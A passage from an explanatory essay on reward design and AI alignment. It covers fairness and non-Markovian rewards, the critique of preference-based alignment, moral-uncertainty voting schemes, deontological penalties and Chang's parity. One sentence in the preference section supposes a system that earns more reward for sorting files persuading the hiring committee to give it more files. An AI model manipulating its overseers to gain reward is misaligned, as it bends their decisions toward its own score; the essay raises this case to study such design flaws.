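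Suppose the screening system receives files from two equally qualified physics graduates who each took five years out to raise children. State 1 is the mother's file and state 2 is the father's. Action a is to interview the applicant, and action b is to reject them. The system's actions don't affect how the files arrive. The committee doesn't mind whether a career break counts against applicants, but insists that both be treated the same.

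Since actions don't affect which file comes next, the expected discounted number of visits to each state is the same under every policy. Multiplying the visits to state 1 by the reward for action a there gives that choice's total contribution, f₁(a). The other contributions work in the same way, so the value of a policy is the sum of one term for each state:

| Mother's file | Father's file | Acceptable? | Value |
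|---|---|---|---|
| Invite | Invite | Yes | f₁(a) + f₂(a) |
| Reject | Reject | Yes | f₁(b) + f₂(b) |
| Invite | Reject | No | f₁(a) + f₂(b) |
| Reject | Invite | No | f₁(b) + f₂(a) |

A reward function would have to score both acceptable policies higher than both unacceptable ones, so the two acceptable scores would need a higher total than the two unacceptable scores. But no reward function can do this, because both pairs add up to f₁(a) + f₁(b) + f₂(a) + f₂(b). For instance, if each invitation contributes 1 and each rejection contributes 0, inviting both scores 2 and the mixed policies score 1, but rejecting both scores 0.

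Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount doesn't help, and neither does letting actions influence which state comes next.

The committee's demand can be read as the moral principle that like cases should be treated alike. This principle concerns how two decisions relate, but a Markov reward scores each decision separately, so the model fails the structure test for any view that includes the principle. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about sequences of decisions that affect several people, calling fairness "inherently non-Markovian" because it often depends on what has already happened.

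The school could avoid the problem by removing the applicant's sex from the file. The two states would then merge, and the system would have to treat them alike. This works only if nothing else in the file reveals the applicant's sex and the system doesn't need that information for another purpose. It also puts fairness into the state description instead of the reward.

Reward functions also fail to capture preferences about states that never occur. Alice may want Bob to act well in a state he will never reach, but no reward function can rank one policy above another if they differ only in that state. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assumption, because both policies lead to the same histories. But a committee might reasonably object to a system that would discriminate against mothers, even if no mother ever applied.

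### Checking whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that there isn't one. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each acceptable and fringe policy, calculate how often it can expect to take each action in each state, counting later visits for less.
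3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. The value of a policy is its expected visits multiplied by those rewards, so every comparison between two policies is a linear equation or inequality.
4. Require the acceptable policies to tie and to beat every fringe policy by some margin, then find the rewards that make the margin as large as possible. If the largest margin is zero, no reward function expresses the task.

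Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be turned into the best one by changing its action in one state at a time, without making it worse at any step. Any such path from an unacceptable policy must cross the fringe. In the two-file example, the fringe contains both mixed policies, and the inequalities contradict each other.

The algorithm is efficient because its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But it needs a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and someone who already has that list may have little need for a reward function. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. For example, a school that designed its rewards for one year's applicants might need new ones for the next.

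To see how common the problem is, the researchers sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings, some sets had no suitable reward. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies differed more from one another. The problem therefore also occurs outside specially constructed cases, but people don't choose their moral demands at random, so the experiment doesn't measure how often those demands lack a suitable reward.

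A second experiment used a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The researchers chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. A learner with rewards from the algorithm quickly found one of them. With the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. So a natural-looking reward can fail to produce the intended behaviour even when a correct reward exists.

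### Repairing the reward with memory

In the two-file example, adding memory to the state solves the problem. Suppose the mother's file always comes first. The designer can split the state for the father's file into two, according to whether the system invited or rejected the mother. The reward is 1 for giving the father the same answer and 0 for a different one. Ignoring discounting, both consistent policies now score 1 and both mixed policies score 0. The reward is still Markov, because the present state contains the earlier decision.

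This repair has a long history in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet received it. The paper describes algorithms that let the robot learn what it needs to remember. In *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022), Abel, Barreto and colleagues showed that a simple way of constructing states resolves their two-state counterexample. Another method is a "reward machine", a small device that moves between a fixed number of internal states as events occur. As *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains, it keeps just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so standard learning algorithms still work.

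Memory can require a very large number of states. If there are 20 kinds of application, and for each kind the system must remember whether the precedent is to invite, to reject, or hasn't been set, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible memory states. A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to others, but it may do so wrongly. For some requirements, no fixed number of internal states is enough. If the committee wants to invite as many mothers as fathers over an unlimited period, for example, the system has to keep count. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that involve counting, which ordinary reward machines can't capture.

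*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) points out that if a system keeps a full record of past benefits, the number of states grows without limit as the period lengthens. It proposes keeping that number bounded by gradually discounting older events. This also changes the moral demand, because an old injustice eventually stops counting. Some people would accept that, but discounting the past is a view about justice as well as a way to save computation.

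The designer also has to decide which cases are alike before the system can retrieve the right precedents. For example, the mathematics works whether or not the designer treats the file of a father who took five years out of work as similar to that of a mother who took four.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences over full histories, which makes it possible to compare the same plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one.

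### Constraints and absolute priorities

Memory repairs failures of the fifth axiom, but some goals violate the original four. Suppose the committee wants the best teaching it can get while keeping its average spending within budget. Plan A scores 5 for teaching and spends exactly the budget. Plan B scores 10 but overspends by £10,000, and plan C scores 0 and underspends by £10,000. The committee prefers A to B because B exceeds the budget. A coin toss between A and C gives an average score of 2.5. A coin toss between B and C gives an average score of 5, with average spending exactly on budget. The committee therefore prefers the gamble containing B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with constraints on averages don't always count as goals in their sense.

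Absolute priorities break continuity. The committee may refuse any chance, however small, of hiring someone dangerous to children, no matter how much better the physics teaching would otherwise be. Then no gamble between Carla and a dangerous applicant is exactly as good as hiring Amir for certain. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study what happens when continuity fails. The reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, and each number matters only when all those before it tie. They find that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning, which is not true of problems with constraints on averages. The drawback is that if one applicant's chance of being dangerous is lower by even one in a billion, the quality of the teaching no longer matters.

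Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, so a person with a perfectly consistent goal can still choose badly. This is a good answer when the violations are mistakes, but not when someone has thought carefully about a constraint that violates the axioms and still accepts it.

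### Four preferentist claims

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors challenge the whole approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They identify four claims behind it:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises a utility function that represents their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
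- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They describe these as a cluster of views and not a single theory, and argue that most approaches to alignment assume at least two.

**Do people maximise utility?** Many systems that learn from human choices assume that the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c). When β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, people almost always choose the option with the highest expected utility. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with two options. Critics object that human errors are systematic, whereas the formula treats them as noise. For example, people choose differently when the same options are framed differently, and they give too much weight to losses. Choices alone also can't separate aims from errors. A committee that keeps hiring weak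 teachers might want strong ones and be bad at finding them, or it might want weak ones. The critics suggest modelling errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly, which keeps the utility function and changes only how choices relate to it.

The critics' deeper objection is that a preference does not include the reasons behind it. The committee may prefer Beth to Carla because she is patient or because she is cheaper, and the two reasons lead to different predictions about the next applicant. The critics propose modelling a decision in three stages: people evaluate the options by separate values such as patience and cost, put those values on a common scale where they can, and then decide. A defender could include patience and cost as inputs to a utility function. The critics answer that this assumes people can always find a common scale, and that concepts such as helpfulness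 are too complex to treat as simple features.

The best argument that rationality requires the axioms is the "money pump". A committee with cyclic preferences among the three candidates would pay a small fee each time to swap one candidate for another it preferred, and after three swaps it would have its original candidate and less money. This is a strong case against cycles. The corresponding argument for completeness is weaker, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Critics also object that maximising many utility functions exactly would take too much computation, and that the standard excludes very little, since even a machine that does nothing maximises some utility function. The standard also permits bad aims, such as hiring only men.

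Developers often collect answers to narrow questions, such as which of two responses follows the instructions better. These answers are judgements about how good something is of its kind, and they reveal little about what the user wants overall. Varying the reward with the context doesn't solve this if the system adds up rewards across contexts. If sorting files earned more reward than drafting references, the system would have a reason to persuade the committee to give it more files to sort. Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system.

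The critics would instead align a system with standards appropriate to its role. They say a good assistant admits uncertainty about what its user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and refuses to harm other people. The strongest reply is that developers should aim at informed preferences, which are what people would want if they knew the facts and had thought carefully. This handles the case of the committee member who relies on a forged reference. The critics accept it as a partial solution, but it doesn't cover cases where someone's informed preferences themselves change.

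**Should a system for everyone combine their preferences?** The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in favour of this. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the system's own, satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose also that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

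U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Anyone who rejects the weighted sum has to reject one of the assumptions that imply it. The critics reject the axioms, and add that comparing different people's utilities needs a separate moral justification. They also point out that the data may record the wrong kind of preference. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories but think, all things considered, that authors should be able to forbid it.

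One contractualist proposal replaces the sum of preferences with standards negotiated by the people each kind of system affects. For a school's hiring system, these people would include applicants as well as the school. If actual agreement is impossible, designers could use the standards that people would hypothetically accept. But someone would then have to predict what people would accept, partly from evidence about their preferences.

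### What followed

The practice has continued since the critique appeared in 2024. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, writes that most AI systems in large-scale use are still built on the assumption that matching human preferences means matching human values. Smart and colleagues add that even methods meant to reflect a range of values treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

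*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends "thick" models of value, which keep the content and reasons that a bare preference ordering leaves out. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preference matching, but it objects to negotiated standards as well, because people with bad values may negotiate standards that endorse those values. It proposes a non-negotiable minimum standard instead. This would prevent a school and its applicants from agreeing to exclude mothers, but it gives whoever sets the minimum a great deal of power.

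Cameron Pattison of Vanderbilt University defends preference-based alignment. He argues that its lack of fixed principles, its local trade-offs and its constant updating are advantages in a complex society whose members disagree, because they let developers reduce obvious harms without first agreeing on an ideal. This is a good argument for collecting preferences and acting on them, but it doesn't resolve the mathematical objections, since even a reward model updated weekly can't represent a promise unless its inputs include the promise.

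Preferentists and their critics differ less in practice than their theories suggest. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts that a single reward is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another. It also accepts preferences as evidence about values. When annotators choose the more helpful of two responses, a preferentist and a critic could train the same reward model on their answers. The preferentist would interpret the score as a measure of what people want, and the critic as an estimate of how well a response meets a standard of helpfulness.

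That difference in meaning affects what developers do when annotators disagree. Counting everyone equally is natural if the score measures what people want. But if it estimates whether a response is harmful, there is a case for giving more weight to the people most likely to suffer the harm, who often know more about it. Equal weighting could produce a system that writes an insult most annotators failed to notice, while giving more weight to the insult's targets could produce one that refuses.

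## Moral theories as reward functions

A designer who doesn't want to rely on people's preferences can start from a moral theory and turn its verdicts into numerical rewards. Someone has to choose the numbers and, since philosophers disagree, the theory. One recent project takes the numbers from scientific models instead of a programmer's judgement. An older one uses several theories together to control a single system.

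### Why hand-set numbers misbehave

Programmers usually set rewards by hand. To discourage a self-driving car from crashing, a programmer has to list every kind of crash that matters morally, such as hitting a car or hitting a child, and give each a numerical penalty. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, cite a survey of self-driving research in which the penalty for a collision ranges from −10 to −1000. They also cite a study in which experts needed an average of four attempts to write a good reward function for a grid of only 16 squares.

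Reward values are hard to choose because the effect of each one depends on the others. In one of Rigley and colleagues' scenarios, a drone crosses a game reserve and should avoid scaring the animals. The programmer's first version gives a reward of −10 for scaring animals and 100 for arriving, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the direct route takes 20 steps and scares animals on the tenth, while a detour takes 24 steps and scares none. The direct route has a discounted return of 100 × 0.9¹⁹ − 10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 9.6, and the detour has one of 100 × 0.9²³ ≈ 8.9. The drone therefore takes the direct route and scares the animals despite the penalty.

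With a penalty of 50, the direct route is worth about −5.9, so the drone takes the detour. But the same penalty can fail on another map. If the animals were at the nineteenth step and the detour took 28 steps, the direct route would again be worth more than the detour, 6.0 compared with 5.8.

### Models in place of hand-set numbers

Ecologists and doctors already use mathematical models to make decisions of this kind. Rigley and colleagues propose using the output of such a model, μ, as the reward:

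R(s, a, s′) = 50 if s′ is the destination, and μ(s′) otherwise.

Here, s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The reward of 50 for arriving is still set by hand. People also still choose the moral principle, and the model only supplies the numbers that express it. The researchers tested the idea in three scenarios, each with its own principle and model.

**Healthcare.** A drone carries a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest, and the principle is to help the patient and avoid harmful delay. If the defibrillator is in use after t minutes, the expected survival rate is

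0.549 × t^(−0.584).

This gives survival rates of 55% at one minute, 37% at two, 14.3% at ten and 13.5% at eleven. An early minute of delay lowers survival far more than a late one, which a fixed penalty per minute can't represent. The reward for a square is its survival rate minus the highest rate on the map, so it is never positive and the drone can't gain reward by circling over a good square.

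**Wildlife.** The principle is ecocentrism, which extends moral concern to whole ecosystems. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how the number of prey, x, and the number of predators, y, change over time:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − axy

dy/dt = βxy − Dy

Prey multiply at rate r until they approach K, the number the land can support, and predators kill them at a rate set by a. Predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by β, and die at rate D. The reward is the negative of the difference between the ecosystems the model predicts with and without the drone.

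**Disaster relief.** A drone drops aid, and the principle is utilitarian. Three formulas predict the damage in an area from its GDP (g), size (a) and population (p):

- Lives lost = 975.8 − 0.4389g + 0.0004a + 0.0702p
- People affected = 205,645 − 96.73g + 0.0954a + 18.02p
- Cost of damage = 17,968 + 476.6g + 0.0425a + 0.2442p

The reward is the product of the three predictions minus the largest such product on the map. Rigley and colleagues multiply the predictions because they assume the three are equally important. Suppose two areas both have a size and population of 1,000 in the formulas' units, but one has a GDP of 100 and the other 200. In the richer area, the predicted numbers of deaths and people affected are about 4% lower, but the predicted cost is 72% higher. The product is 57% higher, so the drone oddly gets a higher reward for helping the richer area. A utilitarian would want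 to know why property damage should outweigh the extra deaths in the poorer area. The product fails the meaning test because it doesn't represent anything that utilitarians say matters.

### What the comparison showed

Rigley and colleagues built five random grids of 400 squares for each scenario. In each grid, they compared one modelled reward with five versions that one programmer set by hand, for a total of 90 runs.

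| Scenario | What they measured | Result for the modelled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Patient's expected survival | Better than the hand-set average, and equal to the best hand-set version |
| Wildlife | Changes to animal numbers and to predator–prey dynamics | No disturbance in any grid; the hand-set versions caused significantly more |
| Disaster relief | Predicted damage in the areas on the route | Total above the hand-set average in 4 of 5 grids, and average per square in 3 of 5; some hand-set versions did better |

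The survival formula did not change the best route in the healthcare scenario. The drone should take the shortest path whatever the exact penalty per minute, so a simple penalty of 1 per step worked just as well.

The paper concludes that modelled rewards are "more consistent". The results of the hand-set versions varied widely with the programmer's numbers, but each grid had only one modelled reward, so its results could not vary. A fairer test would ask several people to choose their own models and ways of combining the outputs. One of them might, for example, add the three disaster predictions instead of multiplying them, and send the drone somewhere else.

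The scoring also favoured the modelled rewards, because the researchers judged the disaster and healthcare routes with the same formulas that supplied those rewards. The best evidence for the modelled rewards is the count of disturbed animals, because the hand-set rewards penalised disturbing animals and still did worse on that count.

### Dividing credence among moral theories

Rigley and colleagues use one moral outlook in each field, but a designer may not know which outlook is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) address this problem by adapting ideas from William MacAskill's 2014 thesis. The designer assigns each moral theory a credence C, their degree of belief in it, and the credences add up to 1. Each theory also has a choiceworthiness function W, which scores every action in every state.

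The obvious next step is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and weigh what is at stake on each theory by the probability that the theory is true. The reward is then

R = C₁W₁ + C₂W₂ + …

Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. It is easy to compute, but it requires the theories' scores to be in the same units.

In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's test cases, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The system can push a large man in front of it, switch it to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed. Deontological theories judge acts at least partly by rules, and the one in this test counts only harms that the system itself causes. It also treats pushing someone as worse than redirecting the trolley. Suppose there are five people in the group, and the designer has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40%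 in deontology:

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −2.2 | **−1.6** | −3.0 |
| The same, with deontology × 10 | −16.6 | −5.2 | **−3.0** |
| The same, with deontology ÷ 10 | **−0.76** | −1.24 | −3.0 |

Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 10 doesn't change the theory, because the unit is as arbitrary as the unit of a person's utility. But rescaling the deontological scores changes what the system does. It switches the trolley with the original scores, does nothing when they are ten times larger, and pushes the man when they are ten times smaller.

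Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that some theories have no common scale, and a similar problem arises in comparing one person's values at different times. For theories, their solution is "proportional say", the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its scores. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney, 2017) argues instead that the content of rival theories should determine how to compare them. This approach could justify a particular exchange rate between harms and broken rules, but someone would have to work out the rate for each pair of theories.

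### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's first method is named after the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A separate learner represents each theory, and they compete for control:

1. Each learner starts an episode with the same budget of votes.
2. At every step, it votes for or against each available action, with votes of any size.
3. The system multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
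4. The system deducts the size of the votes from each learner's budget. A learner that has used up its budget has no say until the next episode.
5. Over many episodes, each learner finds the way of voting that produces the best results according to its own theory.

Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 has no effect, because the budgets stay equal. But the learners vote tactically. In the trolley case, the utilitarian learner spends its whole budget on getting the man pushed, and it always wins because its theory has 60% credence. Both theories rank switching second, so neither learner has a reason to vote for this compromise, and Nash voting almost never chose it in the experiments.

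The method can also produce the same decision regardless of how much is at stake. In a simpler test without the large man, the only choice was whether to switch the trolley to a track with one person on it. The theory with more credence won however many people were in danger. The stakes had some effect when each episode contained two such choices and the learners couldn't observe the stakes of the second in advance. They then saved some of their votes when the first choice was less important.

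### Variance voting

Variance voting prevents tactics by calculating the votes directly from each theory's scores:

1. For each theory, the system estimates Q(a), the total choiceworthiness to expect after action a, given how the whole system will behave later.
2. It subtracts μ, the average Q of the available actions.
3. It divides by σ, the theory's typical spread of scores across the situations the system meets.
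4. It multiplies by the theory's credence, adds up the results for all theories and takes the action with the highest total.

The total for an action is therefore

C₁ × (Q₁(a) − μ₁)/σ₁ + C₂ × (Q₂(a) − μ₂)/σ₂ + …

If the trolley case were the only choice the system ever faced, the votes would be:

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian vote | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| Deontological vote | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
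| Total with 60% and 40% credence | 0.04 | **0.39** | −0.43 |

Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies their spread by 10, so the votes stay the same. Switching wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, the agent also chose this compromise under variance voting, and it switched the trolley more readily as the number of people in danger rose.

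The first step matters because moral choices often come in sequence. In another test, the system has to lie to a guard before it can reach the large man. Ordinary Q-learning, a common way of estimating Q, assumes for each theory that the system will follow that theory at the next step. This makes the utilitarian vote for lying too strong, so the system often lies to the guard but doesn't push the man, which is pointless on either theory. Estimating Q from the actions the whole system will take avoids this problem.

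The main weakness of variance voting is that adding an option that no theory favors can change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, to the simpler test with one person on the side track. Suppose the number of people in danger varies evenly between 1 and 10, and consider only the moment of choice. Adding doomsday makes the utilitarian spread about 54 times larger but the deontological spread only 9 times larger, so the utilitarian vote on the other two actions loses most of its strength. With 60% credence in utilitarianism, the system switched the trolley to save five people before doomsday was added, but would switch it only to save 22 or more afterward. The trained system showed the same effect.

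A designer could delete doomsday from the list of options, but this stops working if a third theory with a tiny credence favours it. The problem may have no complete solution. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without any randomness can't both ignore irrelevant options and respect unanimous preferences, unless a single voter decides everything. Picking a theory at random in proportion to its credence has a worse flaw. A system that did this at every step would eventually shut down the internet if a theory with 0.1% credence favoured doing so.

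Ecoffet and Lehman based each result on a single training run in a very small environment. Where training was unstable, they chose the plot they judged most representative. These limitations matter little for the flaws in the voting rules, which can also be found with simple arithmetic, but the experiments don't show whether either method would work in a realistic setting.

Variance voting removes the arbitrary unit, but the designer still chooses some important numbers, such as the deontological scores that make pushing a man four times as bad as switching the trolley. If the score for pushing were −1.5 instead of −4, the system would push him.

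Later researchers have changed other parts of the design. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets people rank moral theories by priority, with ties allowed. In its example, utilitarianism favours stealing insulin and an absolute theory favours waiting, and the higher-ranked theory prevails. If they tie, the system needs another way to decide. *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets the situation affect credences, which Ecoffet and Lehman kept fixed.

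### Duties as penalties

Many deontologists hold that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. Designers often express such a prohibition as a large negative reward. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a design for self-driving cars, subtracts 100 from the reward if the car deliberately swerves through a pedestrian to reduce casualties elsewhere. It calls this a Kantian penalty, after Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The penalty is larger than any positive reward the car can earn, which is supposed to ensure that the car never chooses to swerve that way.

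But the same design also has a utilitarian penalty for each person injured. If that penalty were 10 per person, swerving through one pedestrian to spare twelve others would carry a total penalty of 110 (100 for swerving into the pedestrian and 10 for the injury), while driving on would carry 120, so the car would swerve. Raising the 100 to 1,000 would only increase the number of people who must be at risk before the car swerves. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, warn that combining different moral considerations in a single reward can hide such trade-offs.

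Adding up rewards also loses the separate reasons for and against an action. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) gives the example of someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still matters, which explains why the rescuer feels they should apologise. If a system received a reward of 100 for the rescue and a penalty of 5 for breaking the promise, its total reward of 95 would not show that it had broken a promise.

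A designer can avoid weighing the duty against other goals by giving it absolute priority over them. Knoks and Slavkovik object that a fixed order is too rigid. Saving a child's life matters more than keeping a promise to meet for dinner, but in other situations keeping a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

Absolute priority also makes risk hard to handle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, many ethical debates use cases in which everyone knows exactly what each act will do. A learning system has only probabilities, so its designer has to decide when an act that merely might break a rule is forbidden. *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics* sets out three options:

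- **Any risk is too much.** This would ground Rigley and colleagues' defibrillator drone, since any flight might kill someone.
- **Only certain violations count.** Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply.
- **Risks above some threshold count.** If the limit is 5%, two separate acts with a 4% risk each are both allowed, but together they carry a risk of almost 8%.

The third option is the most plausible, but it works badly for a reinforcement learner, which takes many small steps. A thousand steps with a 0.01% risk each add up to a risk of about 9.5%. The designer could instead apply the limit to the whole sequence of steps. But then whether the drone may fly over a crowd would depend partly on the risks it takes elsewhere, which seem irrelevant to the people in the crowd.

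Another method removes forbidden actions before the system considers rewards. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a filter applies rules such as "if someone is on the bridge, wait" and "if someone is drowning, rescue them", ranked by priority in case they conflict. The system then earns as much reward as it can from the remaining actions. No reward, however large, can make it choose a forbidden action, so the filter represents a prohibition better than a penalty does. But applying the first rule requires knowing whether someone is on the bridge. If the sensors give only a 97% probability that it is empty, the designer again has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

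### Recasting a theory as a ranking of outcomes

Some philosophers think that duties can fit into a ranking of outcomes. They "consequentialize" a theory by ranking outcomes so that the acts with the top-ranked outcomes are exactly the ones the theory permits. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore proposes taking whatever the theory says makes acts right or wrong and using it to rank outcomes. An outcome here includes the act itself, so if a theory forbids breaking promises, outcomes that contain broken promises rank lower.

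The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a harder case. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, although two broken promises are worse than one. The usual solution is to give each person their own ranking of outcomes. Abe's ranking puts the outcome in which he keeps his promise first, because he has a special responsibility for his own actions. A reward function can easily do the same because it belongs to a single system. Ecoffet and Lehman's deontological scores do this by counting only the harms that the system causes.

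One motive for consequentializing a moral theory, close to an engineer's, is to be able to apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own deontological theory for this reason.

Brown (2011) proves in *Consequentialize This* that the method doesn't work for every theory. Suppose the hiring committee may appoint anyone at least 80% as good as the best applicant. If the applicants score 80, 100 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the committee may appoint the applicant with 100 but not the one with 80. If the third applicant scores 60 instead of 120, the cut-off falls to 80, and the committee may appoint either of the first two. The first case requires the applicant with 100 to rank above the one with 80, and the second requires them to rank equally, so no single ranking fits both. Theories that allow moral dilemmas cause a different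 problem. If someone has made two conflicting promises, and breaking a promise is always wrong, then every available act is wrong. But a complete ranking of a finite set of outcomes always puts at least one at the top, and so permits the act that leads to it.

Even when a suitable ranking exists, it may not provide a usable reward. A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine which gambles between them are worth taking, so the designer still has to assign numbers to the outcomes. For an absolute prohibition, the philosopher James Dreier suggests a "lexically prior negative weight", which nothing lower in the order can outweigh. No ordinary number has this property, so the designer must again choose between a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh and a rule that any risk can trigger. The ranking also covers whole histories, and as the example of the committee's promise to Beth showed,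 a reward for each step can't always reproduce such a ranking.

A rule that forbids lying now, even to avoid telling two lies later, is also hard to express as a reward function. A system that loses 1 for each lie, without discounting, will tell one lie today to avoid two tomorrow. A commenter on the forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* points out that a ranking that matched the rule would have to give infinite weight to lying at the present moment, then move that weight to the next moment as time passed, which a fixed reward function can't do.

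The most general way to build the ranking is to put the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives. This method requires the theory's verdict on every possible choice, so it fails the input test in any realistic setting. As with Abel and colleagues' algorithm, a designer who had that information would have little need for a reward function.

Critics of consequentializing also say that it gets the explanation backwards. They hold that a broken promise is bad because breaking it was wrong, not the other way round. The order of explanation makes no difference to behaviour if the ranking covers every case. But a ranking, like a preference, leaves out the reasons that a learning system needs in new cases. A system that has learned only that outcomes with broken promises rank low cannot determine whether a promise still binds when the person who received it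 lied to get it.

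## Parity and the mathematics that could represent it

A reward function can relate two options in only three ways: the first scores higher, the second scores higher, or they tie. This is true whether the designer takes the numbers from people's preferences or from a moral theory. Ruth Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, which is that two options are "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

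Chang (2002) argues for parity by elimination in *The Possibility of Parity*. She tries to show that some pairs of options are comparable even though none of the three usual relations holds between them, and that vagueness does not explain these cases.

### The small improvement argument

In Raz's example, someone is choosing between equally successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinetist. Call the legal career A, the musical career B, and a slightly better version of the legal career A+. The argument runs as follows:

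1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
5. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists and statisticians were discussing a similar argument about preferences in the 1950s.

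An obvious objection is that one career may be better without anyone knowing it. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is unlikely. Suppose a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a cup of jasmine tea. A slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You have tasted all three drinks, so it is hard to see what relevant fact you could lack. A sceptic could accept this and still say that careers are different, because nobody has the same authority over which career is better.

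Chang's next example is therefore a committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea, by the talent they have shown in their writing so far. After reading everything and consulting widely, the members conclude that neither philosopher has shown more talent than the other. They have positive evidence for this verdict and haven't merely failed to find a winner. This gives some reason to accept the verdict, although careful committees can be wrong.

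She also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. She assumes that one extra dollar of salary can't turn a legal career that is worse than B into one that is better than B. If we start with a legal career so badly paid that it is worse than B, and raise the salary gradually until it is better, we must pass through a career X that is neither better nor worse than B. If X and B were equally good, X plus 50 cents would be better than B, and X minus 50 cents would be worse. But those two careers differ by only a dollar, which contradicts the assumption. So X and B are not equally good.

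### The chaining argument

At this point A and B might still be incomparable. Chang calls two things comparable if some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they compare, such as "better than", and not just how they don't. She uses "incommensurable" more broadly than Raz does, for any two things that no common unit can measure, even if one is clearly better. *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* gives the example of achieving a lifetime goal, which does much more for someone's life than a gourmet meal, although no unit of well-being measures the difference. So lacking a common unit is not enough to put two things on a par.

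To show that some pairs are comparable without standing in any of the usual relations, Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out her argument in steps, which are roughly these:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
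3. A chain of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, with each differing from the next by a small change in one respect.
4. Such a small change can't make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if the sculptor before it in the chain was comparable with him.
5. Therefore Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo.
6. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, a fourth one does.

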